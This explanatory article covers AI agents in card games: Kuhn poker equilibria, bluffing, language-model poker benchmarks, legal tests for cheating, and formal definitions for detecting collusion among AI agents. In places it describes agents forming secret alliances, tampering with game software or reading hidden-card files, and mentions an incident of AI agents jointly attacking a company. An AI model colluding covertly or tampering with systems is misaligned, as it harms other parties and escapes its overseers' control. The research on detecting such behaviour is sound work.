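# AI Agents in Card and Casino Games: Strategy, Collusion and Cheating

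## Hidden information and bluffing in card games

Researchers have AI agents play simulated card games to study how they compete, deceive and cooperate. The games include poker, blackjack and bluffing games such as Coup, and most of the recent players are language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. A program gives the model the rules and whatever its player can see, and the model returns a move, sometimes with a message to the other players. A model in this role is called a *language-model agent*. Some experiments measure how well the agents play, while others test whether an agent will join a secret alliance or tamper with the game's software to win. Cheating can be hard to tell from good play, because it is also acceptable for card players to mislead their opponents and profit from their mistakes.

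Card games are well suited to studying bluffing because each player has *hidden information*, such as the cards in their hand, that other players lack. The moves are public, and every hand ends in an exact number of chips won or lost. The experimenter, unlike the players, sees all the cards, so a bet on the worst possible card can be identified as a bluff whatever the player says about it. Luck is a drawback, but an experimenter can cancel much of it by replaying the same deals. Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, ran 50 games from fixed shuffles, then repeated them with the players' seats swapped.

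In chess, both players see the whole board, and the best move in a position stays the best even if the player announces it in advance. In poker, the value of a bet depends on what the opponent takes it to mean. Someone who always bets strong hands and always checks weak ones reveals the strength of every hand. Poker players therefore need a *mixed strategy*, which gives each possible move a probability, such as betting a particular hand one time in three and otherwise checking it. A *pure strategy* fixes a single move for each situation.

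### Kuhn poker

In 1950 the Princeton mathematician Harold Kuhn, in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, reduced poker to a game small enough to solve by hand. Researchers still use it, now to test language models. The deck has three cards, ranked from low to high as Jack, Queen and King. Two players each put one chip (the ante) into the pot and draw a card, and the third card stays face down. The first player either checks (passes without betting) or bets one chip. If the first player checks, the second has the same choice. A player who faces a bet can call it by putting in one chip, or fold and lose the ante.

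| Course of the betting | Result |
|---|---|
| Check, check | Higher card wins 1 chip |
| Check, bet, fold | Second player wins 1 |
| Check, bet, call | Higher card wins 2 |
| Bet, fold | First player wins 1 |
| Bet, call | Higher card wins 2 |

Each of the six possible deals can be played out in five ways, which makes thirty possible hands. The first player has 27 pure strategies and the second has 64, but most include an obvious mistake, such as calling a bet with the Jack, which cannot win a showdown, or folding the King, which cannot lose one.

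To solve the game is to find its *equilibrium strategies*. A strategy is an equilibrium strategy if it belongs to a set, one per player, such that no player gains by changing only their own. Kuhn found exactly one for the second player. The first player has a whole family of them, and a single number α, anywhere from 0 to 1/3, picks out the member:

| Probability of putting in a chip | Jack | Queen | King |
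|---|---|---|---|
| First player, opening bet | α | 0 | 3α |
| First player, calling after a check and a bet | 0 | α + 1/3 | 1 |
| Second player, betting after a check | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Second player, calling a bet | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |

A *bluff* is a move the rules allow that represents a weak hand as strong, which here means betting with the Jack. In the table, a second player holding the Jack bluffs one time in three after a check. The first player can avoid bluffing by choosing α = 0, but must then never open with a bet on the King either. At the maximum, α = 1/3, the first player always opens with a bet on the King and bluffs with the Jack a third of the time.

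When the first player holds the Jack, the second player, who follows the table, is equally likely to hold the Queen or the King.

- **Betting.** The King always calls, and the bluffer loses 2. The Queen calls one time in three, for a loss of 2, and folds the other two times, for a gain of 1, which averages to 0. Over both cards the expectation is (0 − 2)/2 = −1.
- **Checking.** The Queen checks behind and wins the showdown, for a loss of 1. The King bets, the Jack folds, and the loss is again 1. The expectation is −1.

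The Jack loses any showdown, but occasionally bluffing with it loses no more on average than giving up would.

By the same calculation, a first player who checks with a Queen expects −1/3, whether they call or fold to a later bet. Opening with a bet lowers this to −1/2, because only an opponent holding the King will call. With a King, the first player expects 7/6 whether they bet immediately or check. The three cards are equally likely, so the first player's expectation is (−1 − 1/3 + 7/6)/3 = −1/18 of a chip per hand. Kuhn attributed this small loss to the first player's having to take the initiative.

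Although the bluff gains nothing directly, it gives the second player a reason to call with a Queen, which lets the first player win more with a King. When the first player opens with a bet on the King three times as often as on the Jack, a Queen that calls wins 2 chips once for every three times it loses 2. That averages −1, the same as folding, so the second player cannot improve by always calling or always folding. If a first player using the α = 1/3 strategy stops bluffing, the average result stays the same until the opponent notices and folds every Queen to a bet. The Kings then no longer win the extra chip from a call, and the first player's average loss doubles from 1/18 to 1/9. Bluffing too often is also a mistake, because the second player can then profit by calling with every Queen.

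How much a player should bluff depends on the stakes. Kuhn varied the size of the bet relative to the ante. When the bet is smaller than the ante, the first player always bets the King and bluffs at one fixed rate. Between one and two antes, only the second player bluffs. At exactly two antes, neither player bluffs in Kuhn's solution, the second player bets only with the King, and the game breaks even. The same players, equally keen to win, would bluff in one version and not in another, so bluffing in poker follows from the rules and the payoffs. A bluff by an AI agent is therefore no evidence of bad intent, and an agent that never bluffed would be a weaker player.

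### Exploitability and exploiting an opponent

The example of the first player who never bluffs shows that a strategy can do reasonably well against an equilibrium opponent and still be weak. *Exploitability* measures this weakness as the amount that the best possible opponent could win against the strategy, knowing all its probabilities but not the hidden cards. One seat in Kuhn poker is slightly worse than the other, so researchers usually average over both, which gives an equilibrium strategy an exploitability of zero.

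An equilibrium player has zero exploitability but does not seek out other players' mistakes. *Exploiting an opponent* means departing from equilibrium play to profit from another player's mistakes, and it is legitimate in itself. If the second player folds every Queen to a bet, the expected value of bluffing with a Jack rises from −1 to −1/2, and the first player should bluff every time. If the second player calls with every Queen, the expected value of a bluff falls to −2, and the first player should stop bluffing and bet the King, which now has an expected value of 3/2 instead of 7/6. An opponent who notices either departure can exploit it in turn.

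In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a poker program (a purpose-built neural network, not a language model) against flawed opponents, including one that folds everything, a "calling station" that calls far too much and a "maniac" that bets far too much. In Kuhn poker, the program won about 0.38 of a standard bet per hand from these opponents, while a comparison program trained only against copies of itself won about 0.03. When the experimenters hid the record of earlier hands from the trained program, its winnings fell to 0.09. Against flawed opponents it had never met in training, it won 0.10 with the record and 0.03 without it. A single hand of Kuhn poker reveals one card and a move or two, so the program has to learn nearly everything about an opponent from earlier hands.

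Language models often play in ways that opponents can exploit. *Skill Issue* (2026), a comparison of small models playing in different languages, found that Google's Gemma bet the King at least 92% of the time and almost never bluffed with the Jack. This is close to the habit whose losses we just calculated, and an opponent with a Queen could safely fold to nearly every bet. Gemma also bet the Queen between 42% of the time (in Malay) and 63% (in Hebrew), though no equilibrium strategy ever does. Its bets give away its hand because it usually bets strong cards and holds back with weak ones, which looks sensible when each card is considered alone.

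Training can fix this, at least in a game as small as Kuhn poker. In *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (2026), an untrained Gemma 4 scored 0.211 on a measure of exploitability where lower is better, and an untrained Qwen model, from Alibaba, scored 0.705. Both reached zero after fine-tuning followed by practice against three pools of opponents. But Kuhn poker has a known solution that fits in a twelve-cell table, so these results are weak evidence that training would work as well in games whose solution nobody can write down.

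### Three or more players

Kuhn regarded every simplification except the limit of two players as a way to keep the arithmetic manageable. In a two-player game, whatever one player wins the other loses, so a player who follows an equilibrium strategy and plays both seats equally often cannot expect to lose to any opponent.

The guarantee that an equilibrium strategy offers in a two-player game does not hold with three or more players. Facebook AI illustrated this with the Lemonade Stand game when it presented Pluribus, its program for six-player poker. Each player picks a spot on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, and there are infinitely many of them. If each player works out a different one, they will end up unevenly spaced, and some will do badly even though each played an exact equilibrium strategy.

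Poker has the same problem. Three-player Kuhn poker adds a fourth card, the Ace, but otherwise has much the same rules as the two-player game. The two-player game has 12 distinct decision situations, counting what each player can see. According to *Variable Bound Tightening for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026), the three-player game has 48, and it also has an infinite family of equilibria. *Full street simplified three player Kuhn poker* (2017), which analyses a simplified version, found ranges of pot size in which three different equilibria coexist. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) says that equilibrium play has no theoretical benefits with three players, and that a strategy based on reading the opponents might do better. Its agent still plays an equilibrium strategy, one that earlier researchers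 had singled out as more robust than the rest.

The larger change is that two players can now combine against the third. Suppose the players hold Queen, King and Ace in seat order. The first two check, the third bets, the first folds and the second calls. The third player wins three chips, one from the first player and two from the second. If the second and third players are secretly sharing their winnings, those two chips only move between partners, and the pair gains one chip from the first player.

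Partners can do this without communicating. In the known equilibria of three-player Kuhn poker, the second player always has an expected loss of 1/48 of a chip per hand, but can shift profit between the other two players by adjusting one probability. *Simplified three player Kuhn poker* (2017) found that the last player can similarly decide which of the other two does better by choosing how often to bluff. If the last player is allied with the first, the pair can play in a way that gives the first player the most profit possible, and the outsider cannot change anyone's expected profit. Because the seats rotate, the outsider is the last player, and has this power, in one hand out of three.

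Partners can do even better by planning ahead. *Faster Algorithms for Optimal Ex-Ante Coordinated Collusive Strategies in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games* (2020) treats two colluding poker players as a team that shares its winnings and losses against a single opponent. Before play, they agree on several joint plans and a shared way to choose among them at random. They do not communicate after the cards are dealt. The shared random choice lets them coordinate their moves while each stays unpredictable to the opponent. The best joint strategy is hard to compute because each partner sees only their own cards. Whether this arrangement counts as collusion depends on the definition used, and formal definitions differ.

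### A language model at the table

A language-model agent receives all its information about the table as text. The program that runs the game deals the cards, writes a prompt for the player whose turn it is, reads the reply and carries out the move. The program hides information by leaving it out of the prompt. In the set-up of Dai and colleagues, for example, a template describes the public betting and the player's own cards but omits the opponent's cards.

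The Kuhn poker prompt in *MAGE* (2026) is typical. It gives the card rankings, the ante, the betting rules and the player's seat, and sets the goal of winning as many chips as possible over the long run. It also gives the play so far, and the model must reason step by step and choose between passing and betting. Bigger games need a list of options, so *Can Large Language Models Master Complex Card Games?* (2025) includes the legal moves in each prompt for no-limit Texas hold'em. It offers only a few sizes of raise, such as half the pot or the full pot, although the real game allows any amount above the minimum. Models sometimes return a nonexistent move or a reply that the program cannot parse, so *PokerSkill* (2026) validates each structured reply before acting on it.

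Designers choose what an agent remembers, and the choice matters because the program of Murgoci and colleagues benefited greatly from records of its flawed opponents. *PokerSkill* keeps the conversation only within a single hand. *MAGE* gives the agent past games and its own written reflections on what went wrong in them. An agent that starts every hand afresh has little chance of learning an opponent's habits, and presumably just as little of building an alliance by returning favours. Experimenters can also assign an agent a temperament. *EpiAgent* (2026), which plays five-round matches and rewards only the final chip count, gives some of its players a persona that rarely folds because it believes everyone else is always bluffing.

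The last element is the chat channel. *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 24 games, including Kuhn poker, in which the experimenter can allow short free messages, restrict them to a fixed list of phrases, or forbid them entirely. The agent replies with a message, a move and a brief rationale for the move. The rationales need careful reading because the prompt gives "exploit" and "bluff" as examples of strategies the agent might name, so an agent that uses either word may only be repeating the prompt. A second language model then scores each rationale for deceptive intent. Its definition of deception includes misrepresentation by action, which would cover a textbook bluff with the Jack even if the agent explained it candidly in the rationale. Yet the benchmark also lists the rate of such bluffs among the behaviours that raise an agent's score.

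A model's stated rationale does not always match its move. Dai and colleagues recorded a small Qwen model that held a ten and a three, reasoned correctly that the hand was weak and that folding was best, and then raised. Anyone who saw only the betting record would have taken the raise for a bluff.

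## What counts as cheating at a card table

Poker rules allow players to mislead each other, so a rule against cheating cannot simply forbid deception. Courts, legislatures and card rooms have had to separate cheating from skill in other ways. Researchers who study collusion between AI agents face the same problem, and nobody can be sure what an agent intends.

### Counting cards

In blackjack, each player plays against the dealer, and cards from finished hands stay out of play until the dealer reshuffles. Card counters keep a running tally of the cards they see and bet more when many tens and aces remain, because the odds then improve for the player. Everyone at the table has seen the same cards, and the counter only makes better use of them. Counting without any aid is the best-known form of *advantage play*, which means winning against a casino by skill within the rules.

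Kenneth Uston, a well-known teacher of card counting, started playing at the Resorts International casino in Atlantic City in November 1978. The casino first let him play, apparently because the blackjack rules of the time left counters little to gain. In January 1979 New Jersey's Casino Control Commission restricted reshuffling, which greatly improved a counter's odds, and the casino barred him from its blackjack tables later that month. In *Uston v. Resorts International Hotel, Inc* (1982), the Supreme Court of New Jersey held that the casino had no right to bar him. State law gave the Commission sole authority over how people play licensed casino games, and there was no sign that Uston had broken its rules.

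This did not give card counters a general right to play. The court left open whether the Commission could ban them. It also kept Uston out for another 90 days, because the Commission might have made rules about counters had it known that casinos could not exclude them. In most other states at the time, the owner of a place of amusement could turn away anyone for any reason that did not violate civil rights law. Counting cards in such a state is not an offence, but a casino can still bar a player for it.

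Casinos can also defend against card counters without excluding them. New Jersey's regulations eventually let casinos reshuffle after any round, which takes away the counter's advantage. According to Gambling and the Law's *Dealing With Card-Counters*, an Australian casino restricted one player to bets of exactly A$25 a hand, but a New Zealand court barred a casino from using any countermeasures against a counter, including continuous shuffling machines.

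Unaided card counting is not cheating under Nevada law. The Nevada Legislature's *Crimes and Liabilities Concerning Gaming* defines "cheat" as altering the elements of chance, the method of selection or the criteria that determine a game's result or payments. A counter alters none of these. Another provision makes it a crime to bet using knowledge "not available to all players" of the outcome or of an event that affects it, but a counter's knowledge comes from cards that lay face up on the table.

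The rules are different for a card counter who uses a machine. In 1985, when concealed card-counting computers were on sale for up to $3,000, Nevada outlawed devices that give a player an advantage. The current ban includes software and covers anything designed to track the cards, project the outcome, or analyse the probabilities or the betting strategy, unless regulators permit it. A first offence is a felony. People who conspire to break the rule face the same penalty, even if they did not play or use a device themselves.

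A player may therefore legally count cards mentally, but commits a crime by using a phone to do it. This distinction is hard to apply to AI agents. A language model is itself software that analyses strategy, so "unaided" has no natural meaning for it. An experimenter has to specify what the agent may use, including whether it may write and run a program that counts the cards.

### Edge sorting

In August 2012 the professional gambler Phil Ivey won about £7.7 million over two days at Crockfords, a London casino, which then refused to pay. He was playing Punto Banco, a form of baccarat in which gamblers bet on which of two hands, "player" or "banker", will total closer to nine. It is normally a game of pure chance, and the casino has an edge of a little over 1%.

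Ivey and a fellow gambler, Cheung Yin Sun, reversed that advantage by *edge sorting*. The pattern on the back of each card ran slightly closer to one long edge than to the other, so a sharp-eyed player could see which edge of the next card was showing in the shoe, the box from which the croupier deals. Because every card had the same flaw, this helped only once the valuable cards, the 7s, 8s and 9s, were turned one way and the rest the other.

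The pair never touched the cards. Ivey asked for a shuffling machine, which would mix the cards without rotating them. Sun then asked the croupier to turn "good" cards one way and "bad" cards the other, and Ivey said it would change their luck. The croupier did this for a whole shoe of about 80 rounds without knowing why. Ivey then asked to keep the same cards, saying that he had won with them.

From then on, Ivey could tell before betting whether the first card, which always goes to the "player" hand, was a 7, 8 or 9. A gambler who uses this knowledge perfectly has a long-term edge of about 6.5%. In the five shoes Ivey completed that night after the sorting, the first card was a 7, 8 or 9 in 105 of the 127 rounds in which he bet on "player". The number expected by chance is about 29.

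Ivey sued for his winnings, but the UK Supreme Court held in *Ivey v Genting Casinos (UK) Ltd t/a Crockfords* (2017) that he had cheated and could not collect. Both sides accepted that a betting contract implies a promise not to cheat. Ivey argued that cheating requires dishonesty, and the trial judge had accepted that he sincerely believed his method was legitimate. The Supreme Court held that this belief did not matter, because whether someone has cheated is an objective question about what they did, given the nature and rules of the game. For example, a runner who trips a rival is cheating, although few people would call it dishonest.

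Not all deception is cheating. A bridge player may lead an unusual card to mislead opponents about the hand, and that is part of the game. The court was less sure about a poker player who pretends to be stupid so that opponents take more risks. It did not attempt a full definition of cheating, but suggested that it normally involves a deliberate act to gain an advantage that is objectively improper in that game. Ivey called his technique "advantage play", but that label does not settle whether the advantage was proper.

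The court held that Ivey had cheated because he had arranged the cards. It accepted that a player who merely noticed a difference in the backs of some cards, and took advantage of it, might not be cheating. But Ivey "took positive steps to fix the deck", and the court considered using an unwitting croupier to do it no better than rearranging the cards in the shoe himself.

Under section 42 of Britain's Gambling Act 2005, cheating is an offence even if the cheat wins nothing and does not improve their odds. The section mentions deception and interference as examples, and it covers virtual games as well as real ones.

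This approach is useful for judging AI agents because an observer can often establish what an agent did without knowing whether it thought it was cheating. The court still expected the act to be deliberate, so a model that returns an illegal move because it has misread the rules is making a mistake rather than cheating, even if the move helps it.

### House rules in poker

In blackjack and Punto Banco, players bet against the casino. Poker players win money from each other while the house takes a fee, so its rules mainly protect players from one another. Poker rooms generally require each player to play their hand alone.

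Players may not share their hidden cards. Three-player Kuhn poker, which uses only a Jack, Queen, King and Ace, shows how sharing helps. Suppose two players are secretly partners, the third player bets, and the next to act is a partner holding the Queen. The bet might be a bluff with the Jack, which the Queen would beat. But if the other partner has secretly revealed that they hold the Jack, the bettor must have the King or the Ace, and the player with the Queen can safely fold.

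Players may not dump chips, which means losing them to another player on purpose. In a cash game this only moves money between the two, but in a tournament it can keep a partner in contention for a prize at everyone else's expense. Online rooms also commonly ban bots, which play without a human, and programs that recommend moves during a hand, though they usually let players study with such programs between sessions. A poker site has to find most of these offences in its records of play, because it cannot see a player's second screen or hear a phone call between partners.

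Under these laws and house rules, cheating involves forbidden information, forbidden help, interference with the game, or secret agreement. One scheme can involve several of these. Ivey interfered with the deck to get information that players were not supposed to have, and he did it with a partner under a plan that they concealed from the casino. Bluffing involves none of the four, even though its purpose is to mislead.

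| Conduct | What the player does | Usual verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Bluffing | Makes a permitted move that represents a weak hand as strong | Legitimate |
| Exploiting an opponent | Departs from equilibrium play to profit from another player's mistakes | Legitimate in itself |
| Advantage play | Beats the casino by skill within the rules | Lawful, but the casino may refuse the player |
| Collusion | Coordinates with another player for their own gain at another party's expense | Forbidden in poker |
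| Tampering | Changes or reads the game's software or records to win, instead of making moves in the game | Forbidden |

*Tampering* closely resembles a crime under Nevada law, which forbids changing the normal outcome of an online game or the way the system reports it. For AI agents, tampering also includes reading a file that holds the opponents' cards, even if the agent changes nothing. Borderline cases are easier to judge by asking whether the agent noticed the information or arranged to get it. If a faulty program prints an opponent's card in the prompt, an agent that uses it resembles a player who spots a flaw in the deck. An agent that searches the computer for the file is seeking information that the game was designed to hide.

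The collusion row of the table is the hardest to apply, because partners can collude using only legal bets. Two players who raise together might be partners, or they might have noticed the same weakness in a third player. Definitions written for AI agents have to account for this ambiguity.

### Defining collusion by its results

People ordinarily think of collusion as a secret, intentional agreement that benefits the partners at someone else's expense. *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, 2023) proposes a formal definition that requires only that the partners benefit at someone else's expense. It leaves out secrecy because open collusion does the same harm, and intention to avoid assuming that artificial systems have intentions.

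Their definition applies to games in which players move repeatedly and see only part of the situation, which includes most card games. A *policy* is a player's complete way of playing, and a *joint policy* contains one policy for each player. Write U(π) for a player's expected payoff under a joint policy π. Take a group of at least two colluders and a separate group of at least one victim. A new joint policy π′ is *weakly collusive* relative to a baseline π if both conditions hold:

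- for every colluder, U(π′) > U(π);
- for every victim, U(π′) < U(π).

It is *strongly collusive* if, in addition, both π and π′ are equilibria. Arrangements that meet this condition can last because neither a partner nor a victim has a reason to change strategy alone.

This definition depends on the baseline. If two players were already colluding when the observer started recording, a comparison with their earlier play will show no change. A poker site has no control group to use instead, but a researcher can create one in an experiment. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), which applies the weak definition, compares games in which agents are offered a secret tool with games in which they are not. Agents can exploit each other's mistakes in both sets of games, so a difference between the two is better evidence that the tool mattered.

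### Defining collusion by communication and harm

Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, raise several objections to the earlier definition. They first object that it relies on each agent's utility, a number for how well off the agent is, when nobody knows whether language models have coherent preferences that such a number could represent. They think this brings back the assumption about intention that Foxabbott and colleagues wanted to avoid. They add that the agents' gains and losses may be irrelevant. Their example is a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents jointly attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No agent was worse off, and the victim was not a player.

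This objection is weaker at a card table, because chips provide an exact score and we can count them without claiming that the model wants them. The objection to the strong definition is harder to answer, because checking for an equilibrium is difficult in a large game. Rose and colleagues add that language models may not be rational or strategic, so there is little reason to expect their play to settle into an equilibrium.

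Rose and colleagues also object to fixed lists of colluders and victims, because agents can change roles during a game. In three-player Kuhn poker, for example, the player who can decide which of the others profits changes as the seats rotate. In their view, it is enough that someone outside the group is worse off at a given moment. Finally, they object that the earlier definition leaves out communication. Without communication, they argue, agents are only coordinating or cooperating.

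Their own definition has three conditions for a group of two or more agents:

1. **Communication.** All the members have communicated with each other, directly, through intermediaries or by observing each other's past actions.
2. **Harmful action.** The communication leads every member to take an action that counts as collusive. Each action is either collusive or not, and the party running the system decides which.
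3. **Causality.** Without the communication, the members would not have taken the collusive action.

Checking the third condition requires replaying the game with a message removed to see whether the agents act differently. That is often impossible outside a laboratory, so the paper's working definition drops this condition and requires only that communication and harmful action occur together. Rose and colleagues mention an intermediate option, which requires that earlier communication help predict later harmful actions. This can be checked from a record of play, but it does not prove that the communication caused the actions.

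### The same winnings with and without an agreement

An invented example shows how the definitions differ. Ana, Ben and Cal play poker against each other, and at first they all break even. Later, Ana and Ben each win an average of 2 chips per hundred hands and Cal loses 4, so the payoffs have moved from (0, 0, 0) to (+2, +2, −4). There are two possible explanations:

- **Secret agreement.** Ana and Ben have agreed that whenever one of them raises, the other will raise again, whatever cards they hold. Cal must put in more chips to stay in the hand, often folds, and leaves the pot to the partners.
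- **Separate adaptation.** There is no agreement. Cal folds too readily when two opponents raise. Ana notices this and starts raising with weaker hands, and Ben notices it independently and does the same.

Every bet is legal in both cases, and the betting records could look much alike. But a poker room would forbid the first and allow the second, which is ordinary exploitation of an opponent's mistakes.

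The weak definition of collusion from Foxabbott and colleagues cannot distinguish between the two cases, because it uses only the payoffs, which are identical. Ana and Ben gain and Cal loses, so both cases are weakly collusive relative to the break-even baseline. That may be acceptable to someone worried about harm to Cal, who loses the same amount in both. But the definition would also treat any two competent players as colluders once they learned to beat the same weak opponent.

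The strong definition does better in the second case. Cal could gain by folding less, so the new way of playing is not an equilibrium, and Ana and Ben are not strongly collusive. But the secret partners may not count as strongly collusive either. They often raise with poor cards, and if Cal could lose less by calling more, their play is not an equilibrium. Testing for an equilibrium therefore does not show whether the players had an agreement.

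Foxabbott and colleagues' definition does not directly cover the case where Ana and Ben show each other their cards instead of coordinating their raises. The definition compares two ways of playing the same game, and the formal rules of poker contain no move for showing a card to one opponent. An analyst would have to add this private channel to the game before applying the definition.

The first condition in Rose and colleagues' working definition, that the agents communicate, excludes almost nobody at an open poker table. The definition counts observing another agent's past actions as communication, and poker players see every bet. After a few hands, Ana and Ben have "communicated" whether or not they have an agreement, and so have Ana and Cal.

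The verdict then depends on the second condition, and therefore on who decides which actions are harmful. If the poker room treats any raise that takes advantage of Cal as harmful, both cases count as collusion. If it treats a raise as harmful only when it follows a secret plan, the working definition gives the right answer in both cases, but only because the room already knows about the plan. The definition works better in Rose and colleagues' tests, where the experimenters assign some agents to collude and know from the start which actions serve the scheme.

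Restoring the causal condition helps, but not completely. If Ana learned about Cal's habit from her own hands, she would have raised more without ever watching Ben, so the condition is not met and she is cleared. But if she first learned of it by watching Ben raise and Cal fold, then Ben's raises did cause her to change her play, even though learning from a rival's success is not an agreement with the rival.

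Changing one player at a time would reveal more. If a stranger takes Ben's seat, Ana can no longer use her agreement with Ben, but if she had only adapted to Cal, she could keep raising against him as before. If Cal instead stops folding too much, players who adapted to him separately should lose most of their gains. Partners who share information could keep winning, because their advantage never depended on his mistakes. An experimenter who controls all the seats can run both tests.

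### Definitions based on rules or punishment

Other researchers include the rules of the game in their definition of collusion. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) says collusion usually means a coordinated departure from prescribed rules or norms to gain an advantage at others' expense. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) requires the coordination to be secret and to depart from the rules the system's designer intended. It also counts tacit coordination, which can arise from shared incentives without direct communication. Under both definitions, Ana and Ben would not be colluding if they had only adapted to Cal's mistakes, since poker allows that, but their secret agreement would be collusion if the house forbids partnerships. The UK Supreme Court takes a similar approach, judging an advantage by the nature and rules of the particular game.

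*Colosseum* (2026) is about agents that are supposed to work together. It defines collusion as a coalition coordinating to steer the system away from its assigned shared goal while still appearing to take part. The definition suits a committee or a team, but it doesn't fit poker because the players have no shared goal.

*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) defines collusion partly by how agents enforce it. Agents collude when they keep their payoffs above the equilibrium level at a third party's expense, using a strategy that punishes any agent who deviates. Such punishment can sustain collusion even when the agents exchange no messages. The paper cites earlier experiments in which simple learning programs that set prices in a simulated market came to cooperate on high prices and retaliated against any program that undercut the others.

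To apply this definition to the poker example, we can look at how Ana responds when Ben stops raising alongside her. If they had adapted separately, she has no reason to punish him and may even be pleased to have Cal's chips to herself. If they are partners, she might start betting hard against Ben until he cooperates again. But the absence of punishment would not prove that they are innocent, because partners who trust each other, or who divide their winnings after the game, may never need to retaliate.

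Definitions based on rules agree best with card-room practice, but they apply only where there are rules. Human poker players know that partnerships are forbidden, while a language-model agent's prompt may never mention them. If an agent with such a prompt forms a partnership, and the partners gain while the other players lose, it has colluded in the sense of Foxabbott and colleagues, but it is harder to say that it has cheated. An experimenter who wants to test for cheating needs to state in the prompt that partnerships are forbidden.

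## Poker: from equilibrium programs to language-model tournaments

Kuhn solved his three-card game by hand, but the poker that people play for money is far too large for that. The usual form is Texas hold'em. Each player receives two private cards, and the dealer turns up five shared cards in stages, first three at once (the flop), then a fourth, then a fifth. Players bet before the flop and again after each stage, and if more than one is left at the end, the player with the best five-card hand wins the pot. Two players make forced bets at the start, a small blind and a big blind. In limit hold'em the rules fix the size of every bet, while in no-limit hold'em a player can bet any amount up to all their chips.

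Researchers usually report results in big blinds won per 100 hands (bb/100) to compare games with different stakes. A strong professional wins about 5 bb/100, according to *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026).

### Counterfactual regret minimisation

The programs that first mastered poker learned by playing against themselves. Most of them used *counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR), which Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (2007). The regret for a move is how much more the program would have won by always making that move in a given situation instead of following its strategy. The method runs as follows:

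1. Begin with a strategy that picks at random among the legal moves. A "situation" is everything the player can see, so two deals that differ only in the opponent's cards count as one.
2. Work out the value v(a) of each legal move a, assuming that everyone plays the current strategy afterwards. The opponent's cards are unknown, so this value adds up the results against every possible hand, with more weight on hands that the opponent would have played this way. The player's own earlier choices do not affect the weights. The value is "counterfactual" because it supposes that the player had set out to reach this situation.
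3. Subtract the value of the current mixture of moves. The regret for a is v(a) − Σ p(b)v(b), where p(b) is the current probability of move b. Add it to a running total R(a).
4. Give each move a new probability in proportion to its total, counting negative totals as zero. This step is called *regret matching*. If no total is positive, choose at random.
5. Repeat many times, and keep the average of all the strategies along the way.

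Suppose the totals in one situation are +3 for raising, +1 for calling and −2 for folding. The positive totals add up to 4, so next time the program will raise with probability 3/4, call with probability 1/4 and will not fold.

Suppose the opponent's strategy has changed by the next round, so that raising loses 1 chip on average, calling wins 1 and folding is worth 0. The mixture is worth 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × 1 = −0.5. This round's regrets for raising, calling and folding are −0.5, +1.5 and +0.5, which bring the totals to +2.5, +2.5 and −1.5. The program will then raise and call equally often.

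The average strategy matters because two copies that learn together tend to keep reacting to each other's changes. When one bluffs less, the other folds more, which makes bluffing profitable again. But in a two-player game, the average strategy approaches an equilibrium. The upper bound on its exploitability shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, so halving the bound takes four times as many rounds.

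Oskari Tammelin's CFR+, a faster variant from 2014, resets negative totals to zero after each round, so a move that looked bad early on can return as soon as it becomes useful. Folding would then have started the second round at 0 instead of −2 and ended it at +0.5, giving it a probability of 1/11.

### Cepheus, Libratus and Pluribus

*Heads-up limit hold'em poker is solved* (2015) describes Cepheus, a program for two-player limit hold'em that Bowling, Burch and colleagues built using CFR+. The computation took 68 days on 4,800 processors. They could calculate the finished strategy's exploitability directly, so they did not need a match against people. The result was just under a thousandth of a big blind per hand, or about 0.1 bb/100. Someone who played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would play 61 million hands and still could not show with 95% confidence that Cepheus was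 beatable.

No-limit hold'em allows so many bet sizes that no computer can store a strategy for every situation. Libratus, by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, applied regret minimisation to a simplified game that grouped similar hands and similar bets. During play it recalculated its strategy for the rest of the hand in finer detail, and overnight it filled gaps that its opponents' unusual bets had exposed. In January 2017 it played 120,000 hands against four professionals over 20 days and won 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, according to *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (2018).

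Their next program, Pluribus, played at tables of six, where an equilibrium strategy no longer protects a player from losing. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019) reports two trials. In the first, one copy of Pluribus played 10,000 hands with five professionals and won 4.8 bb/100, with a standard error of 2.5. In the second, Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias each played 5,000 hands as the only human at a table with five copies of Pluribus, which won 3.2 bb/100 on average, with a standard error of 1.5.

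Pluribus played as five copies against one person, which raised the question of whether the copies were colluding. Brown and Sandholm answered that they could not intentionally collude, because Pluribus does not adapt to its opponents and does not know who they are. Each copy had also learned by maximising its own chips, and gained nothing when another copy won. This argument relies on how the program works, so it rules out an agreement or a returned favour without a search of the betting records. It does not rule out that five players with identical habits happened to put the sixth at a disadvantage, which a definition based only on payoffs might still count as collusion. The argument also does not apply to language models, which can adapt to the other players and may recognise them.

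### Language models play each other

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about poker, but their developers do not normally have them play millions of hands to find an equilibrium. In 2025 PokerBattle.ai ran a five-day no-limit cash game between nine general-purpose models. Van der Hoeven's *LLMs Sit Down at the Poker Table* describes four nine-seat tables running at once, with blinds of $10 and $20. Each model had a bankroll of $100,000 and bought in for $2,000 at a time. SweetSoftPillow's *AI Poker Tournament Results* reports that, over 3,799 hands each, OpenAI's o3 won $36,691, Claude Sonnet 4.5 won $33,641 and Grok won $28,796. Meta's Llama 4 lost its entire bankroll.

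The three leaders' profits add up to $99,128, almost exactly Llama's loss. Llama entered more than 60% of pots and rarely folded, and the other models soon tried to play as many hands against it as they could. This might look like collusion in the record, but each model had good reason to target Llama without coordinating with the others.

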